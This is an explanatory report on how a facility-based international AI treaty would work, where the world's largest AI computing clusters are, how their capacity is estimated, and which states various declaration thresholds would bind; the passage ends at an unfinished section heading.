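# Where the largest AI clusters are, and which states a treaty based on declared facilities would bind

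## What a facility declaration is and how large clusters are measured

A facility declaration is a state's formal report to the other parties to an international agreement on where a large AI computing site is, who operates it and how much computing capacity it has. The practice comes from arms control. Several groups of researchers have proposed using it for AI, so that rival governments could check that nobody is breaking an agreed limit on dangerous systems. Such an agreement is facility-based because its duties apply to computing sites. Other designs would apply them to AI models, single training runs or the companies that develop the models.

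No such treaty is in force. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals, all of which were still proposals in July. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from September, also treats international AI agreements as a future prospect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a full draft text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop the development of AI far smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe, but concede that the political will for this does not exist yet. No government has had to vote on their text or any like it, so we can mostly only infer how a given state would respond.

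### From chip to campus

AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are processors built for the arithmetic that AI systems run on. They are installed in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Nvidia's H100 GPU comes in servers of eight, while the newer Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 GPUs. An AI cluster is a group of servers networked so that they can work on one job.

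The building that houses a cluster is a data centre, and several such buildings on one plot form a campus. "Facility" here means the building or campus, which is what a state would declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish the cluster from the data centre because one data centre can host several clusters, so a state could declare the building and still leave out a cluster inside it. States would not have to declare most data centres. The world has tens of thousands, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that only a small fraction house AI chips.

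The sites that matter are those large enough for frontier training. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If H100 chips run at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of them would need six years to do that much work, and 10,000 would need three and a half days. Baker and colleagues therefore reserve the term "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used closer to hundreds of thousands of chips.

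The chips used for training sit in one place because they divide up the work and have to keep exchanging updates to the parameters, which takes very fast links. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs much less traffic between chips and is easier to spread over distant sites.

If large training runs stop needing a single site, as they may, a treaty based on declared facilities will be harder to apply. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers can split training across many distant data centres with little loss. Scher and Thiergart expect separate data centres to act increasingly as one, and they advise inspectors to track the chips and not rely too heavily on the data centre as a unit. That seems right as advice about what to count, but it doesn't rule out facility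 declarations, since every chip is still in a building on some state's territory and someone has to give inspectors access. More likely, a treaty would have to cover smaller sites, and therefore more states.

### H100-equivalents and IT power

A bare chip count misleads, because chips differ so much in speed. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation behind a research group's catalogue of large AI data centres, has the formula:

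performance = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"8-bit" is a compact number format that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use. The divisor is the H100's peak speed in that format.

For example, a site with 50,000 chips, each capable of 5 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second (a round figure, for illustration), would perform 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second in total. Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 126,000 H100e, two and a half times the number of chips at the site.

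The calculation is simple, but the inputs are easy to get wrong. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote a speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that most jobs cannot use and that doubles the ordinary figure. A state that copied the quoted speed into its declaration would report 253,000 H100e for the same site. Product names are also confusing. A GB200 is a pair of GPUs, and an NVL72 server contains 36 such pairs, but people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. Any treaty that required states to declare a quantity would have to define the unit, such as a single GPU, a pair or a server.

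The unit itself has more than one definition. Scher and colleagues base theirs, in the MIRI draft, on the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second. An H100 counts as one unit under either definition, but other chips may not count the same under both. For example, a chip that performs 500 × 10¹² operations per second in both 16-bit and shorter number formats counts as half an H100 under the MIRI draft and a quarter under Epoch AI's formula. The treaty's annex on definitions would therefore matter to a state with many such chips.

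The other common measure is IT power, the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware, excluding cooling, in megawatts (MW). It is useful because outsiders can estimate it from cooling equipment, generators and permits without knowing what is in the racks. It can also be calculated from the number of chips, where that is known. If each of the 50,000 chips above draws 1,000 watts, and the rest of the server and network raises that by Epoch AI's standard factor of 1.74, the site has 87 MW of IT power. To include cooling and other losses, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others, which puts the whole facility at 104 or 122 MW. A power figure could therefore be off by a fifth or more if its source doesn't specify what it covers.

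The ratio of megawatts to H100e also isn't fixed. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, which fits sites full of actual H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a limit set in megawatts allows more computing every year, and one set in H100e covers smaller and smaller buildings.

### Declaring, inspecting and limiting

A treaty can place different duties on a state for the same data centre. A declaration obliges the state to give the other parties true information about the site. An inspection lets outsiders in to check. A limit restricts what the operator may do with the chips. States have long made declarations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the parties provided inventories of their capital ships and tonnage. The MIRI paper also sketches a gradual path to its proposed treaty, in which the United States and China would exchange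 confidential yearly reports, including the locations and capacities of data centres, before there was any cap on training.

Inspection, the low-tech part, means visiting a site and checking which chips are there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classes it as established but invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, each state reports its sites and chip counts and keeps a registry up to date. Inspectors then check for a random sample of the chips that should be there, so they need not count every chip.

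Enforcing a limit is much harder because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership (who has which clusters) from declarations of use. A declaration of use would cover model weights (the trained parameters), data and code, which are an AI company's core secrets. Baker and colleagues would want technology that lets an inspector test this material without taking a copy. A facility declaration is a declaration of ownership, so it reveals much less.

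Satellite images already show the big sites, but Harack and colleagues point out that some information is available only with the other side's cooperation. Through imagery and intelligence, a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's computing and power infrastructure, but not much about the computations. Chips are a good place for cooperation to start because they are physical objects, easier to control than data or algorithms. A declaration provides specific claims to check. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, it comes before verification, which then has to establish that the declaration is both correct and complete.

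The harder part is checking that a declaration is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most existing capacity when they join a treaty, leaving the rest to be found by a search for hidden sites. If that search fails, inspectors will monitor only the computers that states chose to show them. Requiring states to list every large site still helps, because an unlisted one is then a breach in itself, and nobody has to prove what was running inside.

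### The articles of the MIRI draft

The draft's duties apply to any "covered chip cluster", which it defines as one above 16 H100e, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. This threshold is very low, and a single NVL72 server exceeds it. Chips count together if they share a location, are connected by fast links, or work jointly on a task, so splitting a cluster between two buildings would not take it out of scope.

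Under Article V each party must ensure that every such cluster within its jurisdiction sits in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical secretariat. Reporting would happen in two steps. Owners report their clusters to their own government, which may check them against sales records, and the government then files a national register. For all the AI chips in covered clusters, the register must include:

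- their location
- their type and quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the connections between them.

The list omits total capacity, though anyone can calculate it from type and quantity. It also omits the owner and the operator, which is odd given how much depends on them. The chip registry in Scher and Thiergart does record ownership.

The first register is due within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and an updated one at least every 90 days after that. A party must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. Broken chips count as working until the secretariat certifies their destruction.

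The secretariat answers to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, and Article X obliges it to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. If Malaysia joined and filed a register, both would receive the whole register.

Declared sites must be open to physical inspection, and the draft treaty suggests that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Article VII adds continuous on-site checks of how operators use the chips, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-running declared jobs. More sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If the secretariat cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. The treaty's limits are in Article IV and apply to training runs.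 Parties ban the largest runs, submit a middle band for approval and leave small ones unrestricted.

Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres would normally stay where they are and be monitored, while owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

Article X provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party may request one, the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, and the host then has 24 hours to grant access. A party doesn't have to accept more than 20 a year on its territory unless the Council changes the limit. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes against facilities as a last resort, including facilities in states that never joined.

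These are serious consequences, and most of them fall on whichever government has jurisdiction over the listed buildings. In the simplest case this is the host state, where the site is located. But the company that owns the chips may be based in a second country, and the developer who rents them in a third. Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a data centre, because the rental deals are secret. If duties attach to sites, it can therefore be unclear which state must carry them out.

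## Where the largest clusters are and how well this is known

The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and China has about a tenth. These shares are estimates, since there is no international register of AI sites. Researchers make them either by locating the buildings or by tracking where the chips go. Both methods put the United States far ahead, and no known error is large enough to change that. China's share is less certain. Published figures range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

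Nearly all the recent numbers come from Epoch AI, and its estimates share some inputs, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between estimates from separate teams.

### Finding the buildings

Researchers compile a site census by finding AI data centres one at a time and adding them up. On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI's census covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Buildings count as one site if they share a chip owner or an operator and stand within about 10 km of each other, whether or not a network links them.

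The researchers start from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases. They then search satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. While studying Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres they hadn't known about.

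The researchers then estimate power. If they don't already know how many chips a site has, they count its cooling units, measure the fans and work out how much heat the equipment could remove. This can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But their first figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans on the outside.

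Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the estimate is 1,246 MW, and that factor gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. The order of the top few sites is therefore uncertain. Random errors should partly cancel out in a total for 99 sites, but errors from a flaw in the cooling model would not.

The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. To convert megawatts to H100e, the researchers usually have to infer which chips a site has from who owns it and when it opened. For example, they assume that a Google data centre that started up in early 2026 has the two versions of Google's TPU then being delivered. The H100e figures must therefore be less certain than the power figures, though Epoch AI doesn't give a general error range for them.

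The biggest weakness of Epoch AI's census is its coverage. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the census contained 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval puts 21% to 70% of capacity at sites the census doesn't list. The world total comes from a separate database of chip sales, which is built from the shipments of the major chip designers and manufacturers (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

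Some of these omissions are deliberate. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW when complete. A treaty could well require states to declare older and smaller sites too. Other sites are missing because nobody has noticed them, and small ones are the easiest to overlook.

The list also grows as the researchers search harder. In July, Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported just over 60 sites with about 27% of world capacity. Some of the increase since then is new construction, but much of it must come from better searching, so a rise in a country's count over those months doesn't necessarily mean it was building faster.

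### Following the chips

Import accounting uses customs records, rather than a search for buildings, to work out which countries AI chips went to, then adds the chips China makes for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% or so in other countries.

The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which makes trade records a good guide to where the chips go next. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, which is reason for some caution, but its main figures match Epoch AI's own.

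China's share is about 18% by number of chips but 10% by computing capacity, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower models. Its share would therefore look almost twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that measured capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e).

Customs records are weakest where chips pass through one country on the way to another. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared both countries' records for one such route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian figures would wrongly count about $3 billion of hardware as still in Malaysia. Using the importer's records corrects part of this error, but still misses goods that neither country records.

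Import accounting also can't show whether a country's chips are on one large campus or spread across many server rooms. A treaty negotiator would need import accounting to estimate national totals and the census to estimate which sites a state would have to declare.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It excludes chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

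Smuggling is the largest of these gaps that anyone has tried to measure. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China, and the top of the range would be most of it.

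The estimate combines two calculations of the same total. On the export side, Epoch AI lists alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It then scales up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists catch around a quarter of all smuggling, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median for the whole period is about 700,000 H100e.

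These ranges are very wide, and the list of cases depends heavily on two. The first, an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, accounts for about 141,000 H100e. The second is press reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would come to about 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

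Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the total for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work to estimate 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI based part of its model on the think tank's. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites over 450,000, but this is a count of chips rather than H100e. Epoch AI's count is 466,000 chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100e because many of them are faster than an H100.

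Smuggling explains most of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100e, or 5.5% of the world's roughly 22 million, which is in line with the ownership estimate. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to about 8.5%. The world total doesn't change, because it already included the smuggled chips but attributed them to other owners. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate give shares of about 7% and 13%.

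The import-accounting estimate of 10% is well within that range. The method counts some of the smuggled chips, as the Malaysian trade figures show, and it isn't limited to chips from the largest makers. Its data also extend into 2026. For a treaty that binds host states, 10% is the best single figure for China, though anything from 7% to 13% would be unsurprising.

The older figure of 15% for China comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of a dataset of individual clusters in which the United States had 75% of the computing performance. People still quote these shares, which describe early 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch AI's data on clusters, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much of China's computing is hidden.

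The figure for China was a lower bound, yet it led to a higher share than later estimates did. This can happen when a dataset misses many American clusters, which exaggerates China's part of the total. China's real share has probably fallen as well. Epoch AI's ownership series shows a decline, and American purchases have accelerated since.

Official Chinese figures don't settle the question, because they use different units and aren't limited to AI chips. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites a government target of 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10²⁰ operations per second) for total national computing capacity in 2025. The target counts 32-bit operations, which are far more demanding than 8-bit ones, so dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed doesn't give a meaningful H100e count. The result would be about 152,000 H100e, less than twice the capacity of one Huawei campus.

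A newer target has a similar problem. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" by 2030. That would be about 10 million H100e if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or 5 million if it counts 8-bit ones. Either way, the figure is a goal, so it can't be compared with estimates of what exists now.

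### The sites, region by region

The five largest sites in the census are all American. The last row of the table lists Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for comparison.

| Site | Location | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
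| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

The five American sites have 28% of the IT power in the census and about 4.9 million H100e. All of China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 2.8 million using the highest estimate of chip smuggling. The figures are eleven months apart, which makes China look further behind, but the gap is large.

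The ranking changes fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second to New Carlisle, with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 MW, which moved it to first.

Within the United States, Texas has the most sites in the census, with 15. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The American lead looks set to last, because the five largest projects by planned size are all in the United States. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, planned at 2,263 MW and due in 2028.

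Horinger is the best-documented Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page traces it from an official ceremony in October 2023, when land clearing began. The first building was running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100e. A second started up by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the campus to 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December 2026, and expects the campus to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

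Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, an American site. The latest figure for Colossus 2 lowers this to about 5.5%. The gap between the two sites is partly due to their chips, since Horinger gets less than half as much computing per megawatt as most of the big American sites.

A much larger Chinese site may already exist. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.AI (also called Zhipu), the company behind the GLM models, had finished a data centre of about 1 GW that uses only Chinese chips. According to TechNode's summary of the report, *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), only part of the site was operating. A longer Chinese-language account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), attributes the details to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Investors took the report seriously, and the company's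 share price jumped (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

If the site really has 1 GW of IT power and gets as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, it would have about 480,000 H100e when full. That is almost six times Horinger's capacity, but well below that of the fifth-largest American site. It is also about 40% of all the capacity that China had made or legally bought by the end of 2025, so filling the building with Chinese chips could take a long time. "A gigawatt" here probably describes the size of the shell and its power supply. The source doesn't give the number of chips inside.

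Z.AI reportedly has several other clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Hart reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia.

The best-known project outside the United States and China is Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus, starting with a 1 GW data centre. As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* page listed the campus at 0 MW. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings, with 200 MW and 253,000 H100 equivalents, would be running by 1 December.

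That date has now passed, but it was only a projection. Its latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed two partly built shells. Epoch AI then reasoned from a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was over a year late and due in December 2026. No public source confirms that either is running, so for now the site counts as under construction. If the first 200 MW starts up, it will have about three times the capacity of Horinger.

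The war with Iran makes the rest of the campus harder to predict. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners are replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them possibly underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Epoch AI extrapolated its forecast of 1 GW by January 2028 from a picture taken before the attacks.

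If the UAE dispersed its computing, it would have to declare several smaller facilities instead of one enormous one. Any built underground would be much harder for outsiders to find and measure by satellite.

In its overview of the census, Epoch AI names two sites outside the United States, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas. Both are in Johor, the Malaysian state across from Singapore. Uncertainty about smuggling also affects Malaysia more than any other host state. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs are still in the country, Malaysia has 111,000 H100e more than its known sites suggest, which exceeds Horinger's total. If they went to China, import records overstate how many chips Malaysia has.

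Europe has little AI computing capacity for its wealth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI clusters. All of Europe shares the 18% left over in import accounting with Australia, the rest of Asia, the Gulf and Malaysia. No country in that group can have anything close to the American total, although one campus of a few hundred megawatts could move a small state far up the list.

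### Why American sites are easier to see

In July 2026, three of the 60-odd sites in the census were in China. The September edition listed 86 sites, still with only three in China. That is 3.5% of the sites, though China has about 10% of the capacity.

Public documents about data centres are easier to find in the United States than in China, where they are scarce. An American data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the permit documents online. These can list the number and size of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Tax agreements and notices from the grid operator may also be available.

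The evidence is more direct for some sites than for others. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six separate sources on power, including the substations, the gas turbines and direct reports. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At Horinger, the researchers judged whether a building was running from the cars parked outside and from coloured smears around the cooling fans in satellite images, which show that the blades are turning. For one building, they relied on a local government notice and added three months for installing the servers. They also assumed that the racks are 76% full, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

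Chinese data centres are harder to identify than American ones even in satellite images. American substations stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with only the cables showing. An analyst who had learned to spot data centres in the United States could easily miss one in China.

Another bias partly offsets this. Epoch AI sets a lower minimum size for sites outside the United States, to get a more balanced picture of the world. This inflates the number of foreign sites much more than their capacity, since the extra sites are small. Site counts therefore aren't comparable between countries, and shares of capacity are the better guide.

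The census still misses most of China's computing. Horinger has about 4% of the computing China had at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI needed seven high-resolution images to establish that. 凤凰网科技 names Alibaba and China Telecom as the country's leading builders of computing infrastructure, and much of their capacity is presumably at sites that no public list describes.

China's missing capacity may be spread over many sites too small for the census, or it may be in large sites that nobody outside the country has identified. The Z.AI report fits both explanations, since it describes an unlisted gigawatt campus and several clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Which explanation is right would matter a great deal to anyone drafting a declaration rule, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Import accounting can't help, because it gives the same national total in both cases.

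Governments probably know more than this. American intelligence agencies have better satellites than a research group can hire, and they have other sources. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is sceptical about how much the US government knows. It expresses only the hope that the government has a credible secret estimate, and it argues for rules that would make sellers identify their customers.

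### Two ways to get the map wrong

A common mistake is to count all data centres rather than only those with large AI clusters. The United States has 5,427 data centres by one widely used count, but few of them have many AI chips, and the census lists only 99 large AI sites worldwide. Similarly, according to Hanso, China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the category meant for AI. The larger figure is therefore of very little use for estimating how many sites China would have to declare.

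The other mistake is to count planned capacity as if it existed, which can put the UAE second in the world. The UAE campus's announced 5 GW equals a quarter of the facility power of all 99 sites in the census, but on the latest public evidence the campus is using almost no electricity. Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full load it would use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

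The UAE's second place also depends on leaving China out. The Federal Reserve's staff omitted China from their chart of planned clusters up to 2030 because they had too little information about its projects. A ranking based on announcements mostly reflects which governments and companies choose to publicize their projects. The UAE announced its campus with two presidents present, while Z.AI's became public through an unnamed source after the building was finished.

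## How the declaration threshold decides which states are bound

A declaration threshold is the size above which a state must declare a site. Few countries have large AI sites, so the threshold largely determines which states have duties under a facility-based treaty. The United States is the only state with known working sites above 1 GW of IT power. Four states have known sites above 100,000 H100e, and eight have known sites above 10,000 H100e. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100e, so almost any state with a research university or a cloud provider would probably have something to declare.

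### Proposed and past thresholds

The closest thing to a precedent is the US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government the location and computing power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The threshold was meant to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

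Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also set levels in operations per second. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence from 10¹⁷ and impose a cap at 10¹⁹. Aguirre (2025) sets a lower level at 10¹⁸ and an upper one at 10²⁰.

Of these thresholds, only MIRI's would require a state to declare a site to other states. The table lists the others as if a treaty used them for the same purpose. The last column shows how long a site exactly at each threshold would take to perform 10²⁴ operations with its chips running at half their peak speed.

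| Origin of the threshold | Operations per second | H100e (8-bit) | H100e (16-bit) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | set directly in H100e | 16 | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | 51 | 101 | 8 months |
| Aguirre, lower level | 10¹⁸ | 505 | 1,010 | 23 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, cap | 10¹⁹ | 5,050 | 10,100 | 2.3 days |
| Aguirre, upper level; Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ | 50,500 | 101,000 | 5.6 hours |

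The table has two H100e columns because a rule that gives a speed without naming the number format is ambiguous by a factor of two.

The highest threshold is about 3,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips for a site with 50,500 of them would cost about $1.6 billion. The licence threshold in *A Narrow Path* is also very low in practice, since a single NVL72 server is equivalent to about 180 H100s.

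The gap is so wide mainly because the rules have different purposes. A site's size determines how quickly it could carry out a given training run:

time = operations in the run ÷ (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. If the declaration threshold were much higher, undeclared sites could break the ban fairly quickly. A high threshold was enough for the executive order because it was meant to inform the government about who had computing power on the scale of the leading developers, not to enforce a ban.

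The same formula gives a threshold for any limit that a treaty might set. If the parties banned runs above 10²⁶ operations and wanted to cover every site that could finish one within 90 days, the threshold would be a peak speed of about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 13,000 H100e. If the ban started at 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 130 H100e. The number of states that have to declare something therefore depends largely on what the negotiators decide to ban.

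### Sites and host states above each threshold

Globaia (2026) republishes the records behind Epoch AI's census as they stood on 4 September 2026, with a projected growth path for each site. Counting the 86 sites against a range of thresholds gives this result:

| Threshold | Working sites, September 2026 | Host states | Projected sites, end of 2028 | Host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 69 | 8: US, China, UK, Norway, Portugal, Malaysia, Indonesia, Australia | 86 | 9: the same and the UAE |
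| 50,000 H100e | 61 | 6: US, China, UK, Norway, Malaysia, Indonesia | 81 | 8: the same, Portugal and the UAE |
| 100,000 H100e | 47 | 4: US, China, UK, Malaysia | 72 | 7: the same, Norway, Portugal and the UAE |
| 500,000 H100e | 7 | 1: US | 32 | 4: US, Malaysia, Portugal, UAE |
| 10 MW | 69 | 8: as for 10,000 H100e | 86 | 9: as for 10,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | 46 | 3: US, China, Malaysia | 70 | 5: the same, Portugal and the UAE |
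| 1 GW | 0 | none | 9 | 2: US, UAE |

The bottom row has already changed. By the end of November, Epoch AI estimated that two US sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, were above 1 GW. If the Z.AI campus in China really has 1 GW of IT power and comes fully into use, it will also be close to that threshold.

These counts are minimums, because the census misses around half of the world's AI capacity and most small or older sites. The true number of host states above 10,000 H100e is probably well over eight. The 2028 columns also omit any site that nobody had found by September 2026, but they may still be too high because construction often runs late.

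The United States has about nine in ten of the known sites whether the threshold is 10,000 H100e (60 of 69 sites) or 100,000 (43 of 47). Lowering the threshold within this range would bring in more states, but most of them would have only one site to declare.

Outside the United States and China, every host state in the September records had exactly one working site, so whether a treaty would bind it can depend on a single uncertain estimate. If the threshold were 50,000 H100e, Norway's site would be 1.5% above it, at 50,773 H100e, and Australia's would be 7% below it, at 46,488. Both margins are far smaller than the likely error in the estimates, so nobody can tell from public data which of the two states the treaty would bind.

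Whether a threshold of 100,000 H100e would bind China is less certain than the table suggests. In September the records listed Huawei's Horinger campus at 117,000 H100e, but Epoch AI has since cut its estimate to 81,000. That leaves one known Chinese site above the threshold, data centre operator VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 123,000 H100e, and lowering that estimate by a fifth would put it below 100,000 too. Horinger should pass 100,000 when its fourth building opens.

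Which states a treaty would bind also depends on the number format used to count operations. The executive order's 10²⁰ threshold comes to about 50,500 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations, and about 101,000 if it refers to 16-bit operations. A treaty that used the 8-bit figure would bind the six states in the second row, while the 16-bit figure would exclude Norway and Indonesia. The order's wording favours the 8-bit reading because it covered both integer and floating-point operations and referred to a theoretical maximum. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by naming the format.

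### Power or computing capacity

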